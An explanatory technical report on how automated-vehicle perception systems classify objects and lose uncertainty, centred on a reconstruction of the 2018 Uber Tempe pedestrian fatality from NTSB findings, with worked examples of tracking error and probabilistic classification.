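# Perception uncertainty and unstable classification in automated driving crash investigations

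## How does an automated vehicle decide what is in front of it?

An automated vehicle's perception system is the software that turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, with a position, speed and type for each. The vehicle uses this list to decide how to respond to other road users. In several crashes since 2018, the sensors registered the person or vehicle that the car then hit, but the software kept changing the object's type, gave the detection too little weight to trigger braking, or settled on a false description. US investigators have closely examined some of these crashes, chiefly one in 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars hit stopped vehicles.

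### Levels of automation

How much a perception error matters depends partly on who is meant to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and responds to hazards. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways, is a Level 2 system. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), notes that under the SAE standard such systems have only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events. The system is therefore expected to miss some hazards, and the driver is responsible for dealing with them. The Fords in these crashes also had two separate safety functions: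 forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver to a likely collision ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes if the driver does not respond adequately.

Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task, though sometimes only in a certain area or in good weather. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system alerts them. Uber's test vehicle had a developmental ADS intended for Level 4 and a human operator in the driver's seat, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

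The boundary between driver assistance and automated driving has become harder for drivers to see. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of products, nicknamed "L2++", that can drive almost an entire city trip. The driver must still supervise the car, just as at ordinary Level 2.

### From sensor return to braking

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) at dusk when a cyclist 60 metres ahead starts to cross from the right. At that speed, the car will reach the cyclist's crossing point in four seconds.

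The sensors first produce raw returns, such as laser points off the rider and the frame, a radar echo, and a patch of pixels. In the next step, called detection, software groups these returns into an object and estimates its size and position. The software then assigns the object a class, or label. Uber's system in 2018 had three classes for known road users (vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist) and a fourth, "other", for anything it could not identify.

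A single lidar or camera detection gives an object's position but not its motion. The software estimates motion by linking detections over time into a track, and the estimate improves as the track gets longer. Suppose each position has a random error of about 10 centimetres and the sensor scans ten times a second. A speed calculated from two successive scans then has a typical error of √2 × 0.1 m ÷ 0.1 s, or about 1.4 metres per second. That is walking pace, so the software can hardly distinguish a person standing still from a person stepping off the kerb when the track is new. If the two positions are a second apart, the error falls to about 0.14 metres per second.

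The software next predicts each object's path. NTSB investigators found that Uber's software generated several possible trajectories for each object from its tracking history and a typical goal for its class. An object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane would generally get the goal of continuing along that lane, so the label affected where the software expected the object to go. Finally, the planning software compares the predicted path with the car's own. If the two cross, it changes the plan, and the control software turns the new plan into steering or braking. In the invented case, the car has a reason to slow down if the software predicts that the cyclist will cross the road, but not if it predicts that the cyclist will ride along it.

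This chain of separate modules was the dominant design for more than two decades, and it is the one relevant to the Tempe crash. Newer systems depart from it to varying degrees. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that Tesla replaced the chain with a single neural network, running from camera input to vehicle controls, in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines elements of both approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model whose parts exchange learned numerical signals but which also produces explicit objects, and a separate onboard layer that checks the planned trajectories. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems adds risk,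 since even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. A modular system produces a label and a track at each moment, which can be logged for investigators to read later, whereas a single network may produce neither.

### What each sensor measures

Cameras record reflected light, lidar times laser pulses, and radar times radio waves. Radar also measures speed directly from the Doppler shift of the returning wave, but only speed towards or away from the sensor, which is almost zero for a cyclist crossing at right angles. The weather ratings below come from *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, a review by Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025).

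| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures well | Colour, signs, lane markings, visual detail | Distance and three-dimensional shape | Distance and speed |
| Main weakness | Darkness and glare | Heavy rain and fog | Coarse resolution, so poor at telling objects apart |
| Performance in rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Performance in fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Performance at night | Medium | High | High |

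Radar has a further weakness that matters on highways. Overpasses and bridge abutments also return echoes, which can produce false detections of stationary objects.

The vehicles in the two NTSB investigations had very different sensors. Uber's vehicle had eight radars, eleven cameras and one roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres in all directions. Its radars alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wide one reaching 65 metres. The Fords monitored the road with one forward-facing camera and five radars, only three of which faced forward.

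Sensor fusion combines these sources into one estimate. It can happen early, on the raw data; in the middle, on features extracted from each sensor's data; or late, on the results computed separately for each sensor. Fusion allows data from one sensor to correct errors from another. If a camera detects a stop sign, for example, lidar can help to establish that it is only a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus (Waymo, 2021). But data from different sensors can conflict, so developers have to write or train a rule for resolving the conflicts. Uber's software gave some sensors priority over others and recent observations priority over older ones. When such a rule changes which sensor the system relies on for an object, the system's description of that object can change even though nothing on the road has changed.

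### How uncertainty gets lost

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is noise in the observations, such as rain blurring the image of an ordinary bicycle. The other is a gap in what the model has learned, as when a sharp image shows a person in a carnival costume unlike anything in the training data. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that more data can in principle reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first.

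Either sort of uncertainty can enter at any stage. A few laser points may come from a child or a bush. A silhouette may fit two classes equally well. The tracking software may join the detections of two people who pass each other into one track, and even a flawless track does not show whether a pedestrian at the kerb will wait. These uncertainties need not be dangerous if the later stages receive them along with the estimates, but the usual modular design does not pass them on. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, point out that the classifier often produces a full set of class probabilities, but the typical link to path prediction carries only the most likely class and the best estimate of position and motion.

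When the classifier passes on only its top label and discards the scores, the path predictor receives no measure of the uncertainty, and a small change in the scores can abruptly switch the label. Suppose the classifier gives the crossing cyclist 0.45 for bicycle, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.15 for other. The path predictor receives "bicycle", just as it would if the bicycle score were 0.99. On the next scan the scores are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.15. They have barely changed, but the path predictor now receives "pedestrian", and its forecast may change completely.

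Ivanovic and colleagues proposed passing on the whole set of probabilities instead. Five years later, most path predictors still ignored uncertainty from earlier stages, according to Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. There are good reasons for keeping the links simple. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on a competing end-to-end design, acknowledges that advocates of modular designs value being able to upgrade one part at a time and trace an error to its source. The paper also observes that modular systems still lack a practical way to stop errors from building up across the stages while running in real time.

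### Why a confidence score need not be a probability

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each detection, and it is tempting to read 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. That reading holds only if the detector is calibrated, which means that among all detections with score *s*, a fraction *s* are in fact correct:

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*

Neural networks typically fail this test, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes. Training raises the score of the right answer on the training examples, but it does not guarantee that the scores will match how often the network is wrong on a new road at night.

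The ride-hailing company Lyft collected a public dataset of 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, California. Ivanovic and colleagues found that its class scores were nearly always close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, even for objects whose label changed over time. If an object is scored as almost certainly a car and, a moment later, as almost certainly a pedestrian, at least one of those scores is badly wrong. The same researchers also released a dataset from Tokyo with raw scores from a different perception system, and these were spread widely over several classes. Yet on human-labelled scenes from the same region, that system's first choice was correct 96.8% of the time, which suggests that its scores understated its accuracy.

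Some scores are not expressed as probabilities. NTSB investigators report that the Fords' combined camera and radar system rated its detections from 0 to 5, and that AEB required a 5. Such a scale ranks detections and supports a threshold, but it doesn't show how often a detection rated 3 is a real obstacle. Researchers are still developing better measures. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) introduced a benchmark for the uncertainty estimates of three-dimensional object detectors because no unified one existed.

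### Four kinds of failure

"The car failed to see it" can describe four quite different events. The examples here are invented.

The vehicle may never detect the object. For example, when a black tyre lies on wet asphalt at night, the camera may pick up no contrast and spray may scatter the laser pulses. The list of objects then has no entry for that stretch of road, and no later stage of processing can correct the omission.

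The system can also detect an object with too little confidence to act. Suppose a van has stalled in fog. The radar detects something motionless in the lane ahead, but the camera cannot confirm it. The braking function requires both sensors to agree, so the car continues at full speed even though the van is on its list of detected objects.

Classification instability means that the class assigned to one physical object keeps changing. A child on a scooter, for example, might be classified as a pedestrian in one scan, a bicycle a few scans later, then "other", then a pedestrian again. The object stays in view throughout, but the forecast of its path may restart with each new label. Only a small share of objects are affected, but the total number is large. In the Lyft data, Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1% of all tracked road users changed class while being tracked. Most of the changes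 were to or from "unknown", but about 14,500 road users switched from one known class to another, including a pedestrian next to the automated vehicle who was relabelled a "car" while waiting to cross. Most of the changes were more than momentary errors, since replacing each label with the majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the cases.

A confident error is a false estimate that the system treats as settled. For example, the software might steadily classify a road worker crouching at the kerb in an orange jacket as a traffic cone, with a score of 0.97. Because the software predicts that a cone will stay still, the car keeps its speed and leaves no extra room. This type of failure gives the least warning. A more cautious design could respond to an unstable label or a low score, but here no internal signal indicates a problem.

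### The two federal agencies

Most of what the public knows about such failures in the United States comes through two bodies with different jobs. One is the NTSB, an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. It cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In 2022 it recommended that new vehicles come with systems to detect drunk drivers. The following year there was still no timetable for a rule, so it marked the response "unacceptable", and in March 2026 it repeated the recommendation.

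The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has the power to set vehicle safety standards, investigate defects and oversee recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the event, including any that killed someone, set off an airbag or sent a person to hospital. It looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety in models or systems on the road, and one crash may be only a small part of the evidence. After a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, that involved a Level 2 system, the NTSB did not rule on whether the system was defective. It recommended that NHTSA evaluate the system and ensure that the manufacturer corrected any defects.

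## What did Uber's test vehicle perceive before the Tempe crash?

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 SUV running experimental driving software developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The group gave NTSB investigators the vehicle's recorded data and a playback of its sensor output. The investigators used these to reconstruct, to a tenth of a second, how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. The timeline appears in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper released in November 2019, and in the agency's final report, released later that month.

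### The road and the sensors

The SUV was travelling north at about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand of two through lanes. The other through lane was to its left, followed by two left-turn lanes just beginning to form beside a wide landscaped median. Herzberg walked east from the median, crossing from the SUV's left to its right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to it. The median also had an X of red brick that looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced the brick with rocks. The road was dry and had working street lamps. The SUV was on its second lap of a test route that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. Its operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking down at a phone.

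Two of the SUV's eight radars and three of its cameras faced forward, and two of those cameras formed a long-range stereo pair. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber was not using the close-range cameras or the ultrasonic sensors that night, but these reached only about five metres and could not have helped at this distance. The explanation for the crash lies mostly in how the software processed the sensor data, not in a broken sensor.

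### Goals and tracking history

Uber's software forecast an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already located it) and the typical goal for its class. It normally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", which it treated as stationary and disregarded as an obstacle unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Pedestrians got an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could still forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it continually detected the person and classified them as a pedestrian.

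A design rule made the software's path predictions depend heavily on how it classified an object. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and started the new prediction from the goal of the new class, if that class had one. NTSB investigators found that the software tracked Herzberg continuously until the crash, but after each change of class it predicted her path as if she were a new object. Uber dropped this rule after the crash.

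The system gave no object class the goal of jaywalking (crossing a road away from a crosswalk), although Uber knew that people did this. Its operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers. The NTSB wrote in one part of its report that operators met jaywalkers "routinely" on test drives, and in another that they did so "occasionally". On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists using this stretch of Mill Avenue, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers.

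### The last 5.6 seconds

The table gives each change of class or predicted path that the investigators reported. Each entry holds until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and class | Predicted path | In the SUV's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the left through lane | No |
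| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary and along the left through lane, alternating | No |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the SUV's own lane | Fully |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet ahead of the SUV and about 10 feet from the median, in the middle of the two left-turn lanes. The software labelled her a vehicle, and the radar estimated her speed. That estimate probably did little to help predict her movement, because she was walking almost at right angles to the radar's line of sight.

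The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. At the SUV's speed, that put it roughly 325 feet (99 metres) from her, which is about the lidar's stated range and may be why the radar detected her first. The software changed her label from "vehicle" to "other" and treated her as a new object with no tracking history and no known velocity, even though it used sensor fusion and the radar had just estimated her speed. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the history was missing because this was the lidar's first detection of the object. Her tracking history was therefore first lost in the change from radar to lidar, before any change in the lidar's own classification. The loss was small because only 0.4 seconds of radar data preceded it.

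The software kept classifying the pedestrian as "other" for a full second. The stable label did not help, because the software assigned no goal to objects in that class and treated them as stationary. At 4.2 seconds before impact the label changed to "vehicle", which again left the software with no motion history to use for her. By 3.9 seconds it had enough new history to predict her motion. It combined this with the usual goal for a vehicle and predicted that she would travel along the left through lane.

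She had in fact just stepped into that lane, and the SUV was about 243 feet from the point of impact. The software located her correctly, but its estimate of her direction was off by about 90 degrees.

Over the next second or so, the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". After each switch, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was. Whenever a label lasted, it predicted that she would follow the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the SUV's lane, so neither called for the SUV to slow down.

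The label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. A tenth of a second later the software again forecast travel along the left lane, and it kept both the label and the forecast until 1.5 seconds before impact. This part of the timeline is the hardest to explain by unstable labels alone. For a full second the label did not change and the software could use the positions it was collecting as Herzberg walked across the lane towards the SUV's path, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. The investigators attribute this forecast to her tracking history together with the goal assigned to a bicycle. They do not explain why a second of sideways movement did not outweigh that goal, and they caution that path prediction depended on many factors that their table leaves out.

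At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label went back to "other" and the predicted path to stationary. Herzberg was now partly in the SUV's lane, so the software could no longer ignore her, and it planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so this plan, though reasonable for a stationary object, took the SUV towards the space she was about to enter. The plan remained valid for the next two data points in the log, and then she was too far into the lane for it to work.

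The label changed for the last time 1.2 seconds before impact, when it returned to "bicycle". The software again predicted that the bicycle would follow its lane, but that lane was now the SUV's, which put her fully in the vehicle's path. The software registered an emergency only at this point. It had located her correctly but was still predicting the wrong movement, and none of the logged forecasts showed her crossing the road.

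By design, the software then delayed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the data do not show whether the slowdown began before the operator took the steering wheel. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, about 6 mph below its peak speed. It had slowed for a right turn at the next junction on its route, not in response to her. The software had planned that deceleration 3.6 seconds before the crash.

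### Discrepancies in the record

The investigators' accounts differ on some details. NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, put the first radar and lidar observations at about 6 seconds before impact and the emergency at 1.3 seconds. It listed the labels in the order unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. The text of the later *Vehicle Automation Report* similarly lists "other" first, but the table in the same document begins with the radar's "vehicle". The order in the *Preliminary Report* and the order in the later report's text both make sense if they start from the first lidar detection.

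A larger gap is that the investigators credit every class in the timeline to radar or lidar, although Uber also used camera images to detect and classify objects. The software fused these images with lidar and radar data. The NTSB wrote in its analysis that lidar, radar and camera detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but in its timeline it credits that detection to radar alone. Investigators could not see Herzberg in the forward-facing camera recordings until about 2 seconds before the collision. Her shoes appeared first, then the wheel rims of the bicycle.

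The recordings probably make the street look darker than it was. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the SUV slowly towards a colleague who was dressed like Herzberg and holding a bicycle, and could see her from 637 feet away. The officer knew she was there and was looking for her, so the distance is weak evidence of what Uber's image software could have extracted. The investigators do not report what the software did extract.

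Templeton (2019), in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, asked whether the camera-based detection was switched off or just not very good. He pointed out that a person walking a bicycle is only a diffuse blob of lidar points until the vehicle gets close, so a camera should be most useful at longer range. Ordinary cameras have trouble with a figure moving in and out of pools of street light, but developers were already addressing this by combining brighter and darker exposures of the same scene. Templeton thought such techniques should have given Uber's cameras a good image of the pedestrian.

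### Does the missing crosswalk explain the wrong label?

The NTSB said the software failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian and predicted her path wrongly "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk", and because Uber had not designed the system with jaywalkers in mind. Based on the evidence in the report, this explains the wrong path prediction but not the failure to label her a pedestrian.

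The order of the steps in Uber's software implies that it could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software classified an object first and then gave it a goal that depended on the class. The crosswalk rule belonged to the second step, where it withheld a goal from pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, so it could apply only to someone the software had already labelled a pedestrian. The software also had a provision for forecasting a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's velocity, which would make no sense if it could recognise pedestrians only at crosswalks.

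Elsewhere in the final report, the NTSB treated the wrong label and the wrong forecast separately. It wrote that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It then listed three reasons for the wrong forecast: the system did not identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, did not use the history of objects whose class had changed, and had no jaywalking goal to assign. To explain the wrong label, the NTSB said only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

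Location may have affected the label in a way the investigators did not describe. A classifier can take map data as an input, and one trained mostly on pedestrians at crosswalks might do worse elsewhere. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Uber's model used nearness to a crosswalk to classify pedestrians. Neither NTSB document supports this. Both describe classification as a fusion of lidar, radar and camera data, and they mention crosswalks only when discussing goals.

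The bicycle is a more likely cause. Templeton thought that the software probably failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian because she was walking a bicycle. It was on her left, the side away from the approaching SUV, so the sensors faced a person walking in front of a riderless bicycle seen from the side. That shape matches neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist. This would help explain the labels "bicycle" and perhaps "other", but it does less to explain "vehicle", which kept recurring until 2.7 seconds before impact. The published timeline gives only the labels the software chose, not their scores, so nobody outside Uber can tell whether "pedestrian" was ever close to being chosen.

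Templeton also argued that the crosswalk rule played no part in the crash. He is right in a narrow sense, because the rule applied only to objects labelled "pedestrian" and the software never gave Herzberg that label. But a steady "pedestrian" label might have been better for her. The software would not have assigned her a goal, but it could have used her velocity to predict that she would cross. When it labelled her a "bicycle", it assigned her the goal of travelling along the lane.

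But the rule was part of a wider omission that did matter. None of the goals the investigators describe led across the road at that spot, whatever the object's class. The *Vehicle Automation Report* hints at this when it faults the system for not predicting her goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist". A crossing goal for bicycles could have given the software an alternative to its forecast during the second when the label held steady. Templeton regarded discarding the tracking history as the real technical error, since classification errors happen all the time and tracking is supposed to make up for them. His view fits the rapid switching between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact well, but fits the steady second that followed less well.

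### What press accounts got wrong

Uber's software had been tracking Herzberg for more than five seconds when the SUV hit her, and by then she had walked across most of a turning lane and the whole of the left through lane. Much of the early coverage assumed that the sensors had missed her. Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology's Blind Spots*, written within days of the crash, reported that the cameras and other sensors "apparently did not detect the victim". It also repeated a police statement that the SUV was doing 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, when the limit was 45. The operator had told police that Herzberg appeared like a flash, and Discover's *Video Shows Self-Driving Uber Inaction in Pedestrian Death* quoted the Tempe police chief, who thought the collision would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode".

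The *Preliminary Report* refuted the idea that the car "did not see" the pedestrian, and news outlets reported this the same day. Fortune's headline, *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), was much closer to the truth but slightly overstated what the car perceived. The sensors registered the pedestrian, but the software never identified her as one.

Another early explanation, that the software detected Herzberg but disregarded her, fits the final second before impact but not the earlier part of the timeline. Meyer (2018) relayed in Fortune a report by the technology news site The Information that the system had detected her but decided that "it didn't need to react right away". The report attributed this to how Uber had tuned the software's reactions to objects in its path. In the final second, a precaution against false alarms did delay braking.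 Until 1.5 seconds before impact, however, the software had not predicted a conflict, because each of its forecasts placed her outside the SUV's lane.

A new error spread in November 2019, when the NTSB released its technical documents. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* said that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, although it described the loss of tracking history correctly. Fink (2019), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn't Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*, quoted a news report's stronger claim that Uber had not designed the software to detect people outside crosswalks at all. Fox News likewise reported that the car "was unable to detect jaywalkers". The headline of Beene and Levin (2019), *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, said that nobody had programmed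 the car to "spot" jaywalkers, but the article correctly reported that radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Smart Cities Dive made a different mistake by listing "pedestrian" among the labels the system alternated between, although one of the main findings was that the system never used that label.

The reporters' crosswalk error was somewhat understandable, since the NTSB's own sentence can easily be read that way. Templeton had made the same mistake in his earlier coverage and corrected it after the agency's public hearing on 19 November. Eleven days before the hearing, Insurance Journal (2019) had avoided the error by choosing its verb more carefully, reporting that the vehicle "couldn't anticipate the actions of jaywalkers".

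## Why did a change of label erase the pedestrian's motion?

Each time Uber's software changed Herzberg's label, it ignored her past positions when it forecast her path, even though those positions were the same whether it labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this rule but doesn't give Uber's reason for it. Other developers also link an object's predicted motion to its label, which is sensible as long as the label is reliable.

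### Why designers tie motion to class

To follow an object from one reading to the next, a tracker needs a motion model, an assumption about how the object's position and speed can change. A car cannot slide sideways, for example, but a pedestrian can turn on the spot. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that a standard model of wheeled motion constrains pedestrians too much. *Multi-target Tracking Algorithm with Adaptive Motion Model for Autonomous Urban Driving* (2020) derives separate sets of models for cars and pedestrians, and uses the object's class to choose between them. When the class changes, some of the tracker's earlier calculations, such as a turning rate, may rest on the wrong assumptions.

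Trackers can also use class to help decide which detections belong to the same object. *Open3DTrack* (2024) describes an existing tracker that uses the top speed of each class to limit which new detections can continue a track. If a detection appears 1.5 metres from an object's last position a tenth of a second later, the implied speed is 15 metres per second, which is plausible for a car but not for a pedestrian. Some trackers go further and link only detections of the same class. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) warns that a single classification error can then interrupt the track.

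A new label can also indicate a new object. *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter* (2021) states that a target's class does not change with time. If the label changes, either one of the labels was wrong or the tracker has treated two objects as one. After a label change, Uber's path prediction always treated the object as new. The NTSB's final report calls objects with changed classifications "nonpersisting".

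Often, though, the error is in the label. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside tracker that gave a single object several labels in turn while its estimate of the object's size was still growing. In 47 of 48 cases, the tracker gave the right label for most of the track. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, who looked about as wide as a pedestrian.

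An object's earlier positions remain valid even if its class really changes. Someone pushing a bicycle may get on and ride away, but that does not change where they were a second earlier. Software could therefore replace the old motion model and fit the new one to the stored positions.

### What a reset costs

The cost of discarding the positions can be calculated for an illustrative case. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second and each position has a random error of 0.2 metres. The software estimates the object's speed by fitting a straight line to its positions over time. The standard error of that speed, which is the typical size of the mistake, is:

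standard error = σ ÷ √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here σ is the position error, tᵢ is the time of each reading and t̄ is the average of those times. With two readings, each is 0.05 seconds from the average, so the squared differences sum to 0.005 and the standard error is 0.2 ÷ √0.005, or about 2.8 metres per second. With eleven readings spread over one second, the sum is 1.1 and the standard error falls to about 0.19 metres per second. The last column of the table compares these errors with a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second.

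| Readings since the reset | Time covered | Standard error of speed | Walking speed ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 1.4 m/s | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 0.9 m/s | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s | 2.9 |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 0.19 m/s | 7.3 |

For the first 0.2 seconds after a reset, the error in estimated speed is at least as large as the walking speed, so the software cannot distinguish a person crossing the road from one standing in it. After one second, it can clearly distinguish them. The error falls quickly because a longer track has more readings, spread over more time. Doubling the length of a long track cuts the error by a factor of nearly three.

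Real trackers that keep their history reach similar accuracy. In *SDVTracker*, Gautam, Meyer and colleagues tested several tracking methods on urban driving data recorded ten times a second. The average error in pedestrians' velocity was between 0.13 and 0.19 metres per second, depending on the method and the sensors. The comparison with the example is only rough, because these averages come from a more elaborate filter than a straight-line fit.

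Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the Tempe crash, Herzberg's label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". If it switched four times at even intervals, each label lasted about 0.2 seconds, or three readings at the assumed rate. Each switch would then have erased her motion history just as her sideways movement was becoming distinguishable from the noise. By then, the lidar had been detecting her for up to 2.5 seconds. If she walked steadily, 26 readings over that time would have been enough to estimate her speed to within about 0.05 metres per second.

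### The class goal outweighed the movement

The resets explain only some of the wrong forecasts. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label "vehicle" had lasted for 0.3 seconds, and at 2.5 seconds the label "bicycle" had lasted for 0.1 seconds. Both times the software combined this history with the class goal and predicted travel along the left lane. On the illustrative figures, such short histories leave errors of 0.9 and 2.8 metres per second, so it was reasonable for the goal to outweigh the history at first.

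Keeping the same forecast was much less reasonable after the label "bicycle" had held for a full second. At 1.4 metres per second, a walker moves 1.4 metres sideways in that time, seven times the assumed position error. The lack of forward movement is even stronger evidence. A cyclist riding along the lane at 4 metres per second would have moved 4 metres up the road, twenty times the position error, while a person crossing at right angles would hardly have moved up the road at all.

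Giving some weight to an object's likely goal is useful when forecasting its path. A car waiting in a lane will probably set off along it, but a forecast based only on the car's past movement would keep it stationary. But the goal is a prior assumption, and observed movement should be able to override it. The published log shows that Uber's software relied on the goal even when the evidence against it should have been strong, but not how the software weighed the goal against observed movement.

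Keeping the history of Herzberg's movement was necessary to predict her path correctly, but probably not sufficient, because the software may have had no suitable path to choose. In probability theory, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Similarly, if the software chose only among paths that served the goals described for vehicles and bicycles, none of which led across Mill Avenue, even a perfect record of her movement could have shown that each one fit poorly without producing the right one.

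### One track, several classes

A tracker can instead keep a single track for each object and give it a probability for every class. Engineers developed this method for military and air surveillance well before the Tempe crash. *Joint target tracking and classification using radar and ESM sensors* (Challa and Pulford, 2001) combines radar data with electronic support measures, which pick up a target's own transmissions, and uses motion to help identify the target.

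*Joint Target Tracking and Classification with Particle Filtering and Mixture Kalman Filtering* (Angelova and Mihaylova, 2006) applied the idea to simulated aircraft that could be commercial or military. It assumed speeds of 100 to 300 metres per second for commercial aircraft and 150 to 650 for military ones, and allowed military aircraft much sharper turns. One filter tracked the target as a commercial aircraft and another tracked it as a military one. If the target flew at 500 metres per second or turned very sharply, the military filter fitted the data better and the military class became more probable. The method needed neither an image of the aircraft nor a separate identity sensor.

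The probabilities follow Bayes' rule:

P(class | all readings) = P(new reading | class, earlier readings) × P(class | earlier readings) ÷ the sum of the same product over all classes

Suppose an object is in the middle of the lane to the left of an automated car. Based on the object's appearance, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "vehicle", 0.40 to "bicycle" and 0.10 to "pedestrian". The object then moves sideways towards the car's lane, a movement we assume is twice as likely for a bicycle as for a vehicle, and seven times as likely for a pedestrian as for a vehicle. Multiplying each probability by its relative likelihood gives 0.50, 0.80 and 0.70. Dividing these by their sum, 2.0, gives new probabilities of 0.25 for "vehicle", 0.40 for "bicycle" and 0.35 for "pedestrian".

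| Class | Before | After | Chance of entering the car's path, given the class | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| Bicycle | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

"Bicycle" is now the most likely class. A path predictor that received only this label would estimate a 5% chance of a conflict. If it received the probabilities of all three classes, it would estimate about 23%, nearly all of it from "pedestrian". If the developer accepts twenty unneeded gentle slowdowns for every needed one, the car should slow gently whenever the chance of a conflict exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At 23% it should clearly slow down, even though the object is probably not a pedestrian. For hard braking, the developer might accept only one false alarm for each real emergency, which would require a chance of at least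 50%. A second, equally informative stretch of sideways movement would raise the probability of "pedestrian" to 70%.

Angelova and Mihaylova weight each class's estimate by its probability and add the results. This is a sensible way to estimate where a target is now, but it can mislead a planner about where the target will go. In the road example, a pedestrian would move 2.8 metres sideways in two seconds, while a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. With a pedestrian probability of 0.35, the weighted average is 0.35 × 2.8, or about 1 metre. If the lanes are 3.6 metres wide, that average position is still in the neighbouring lane, whereas a pedestrian would be a metre inside the car's lane. The planner therefore needs the separate forecasts and their probabilities as well as the average.

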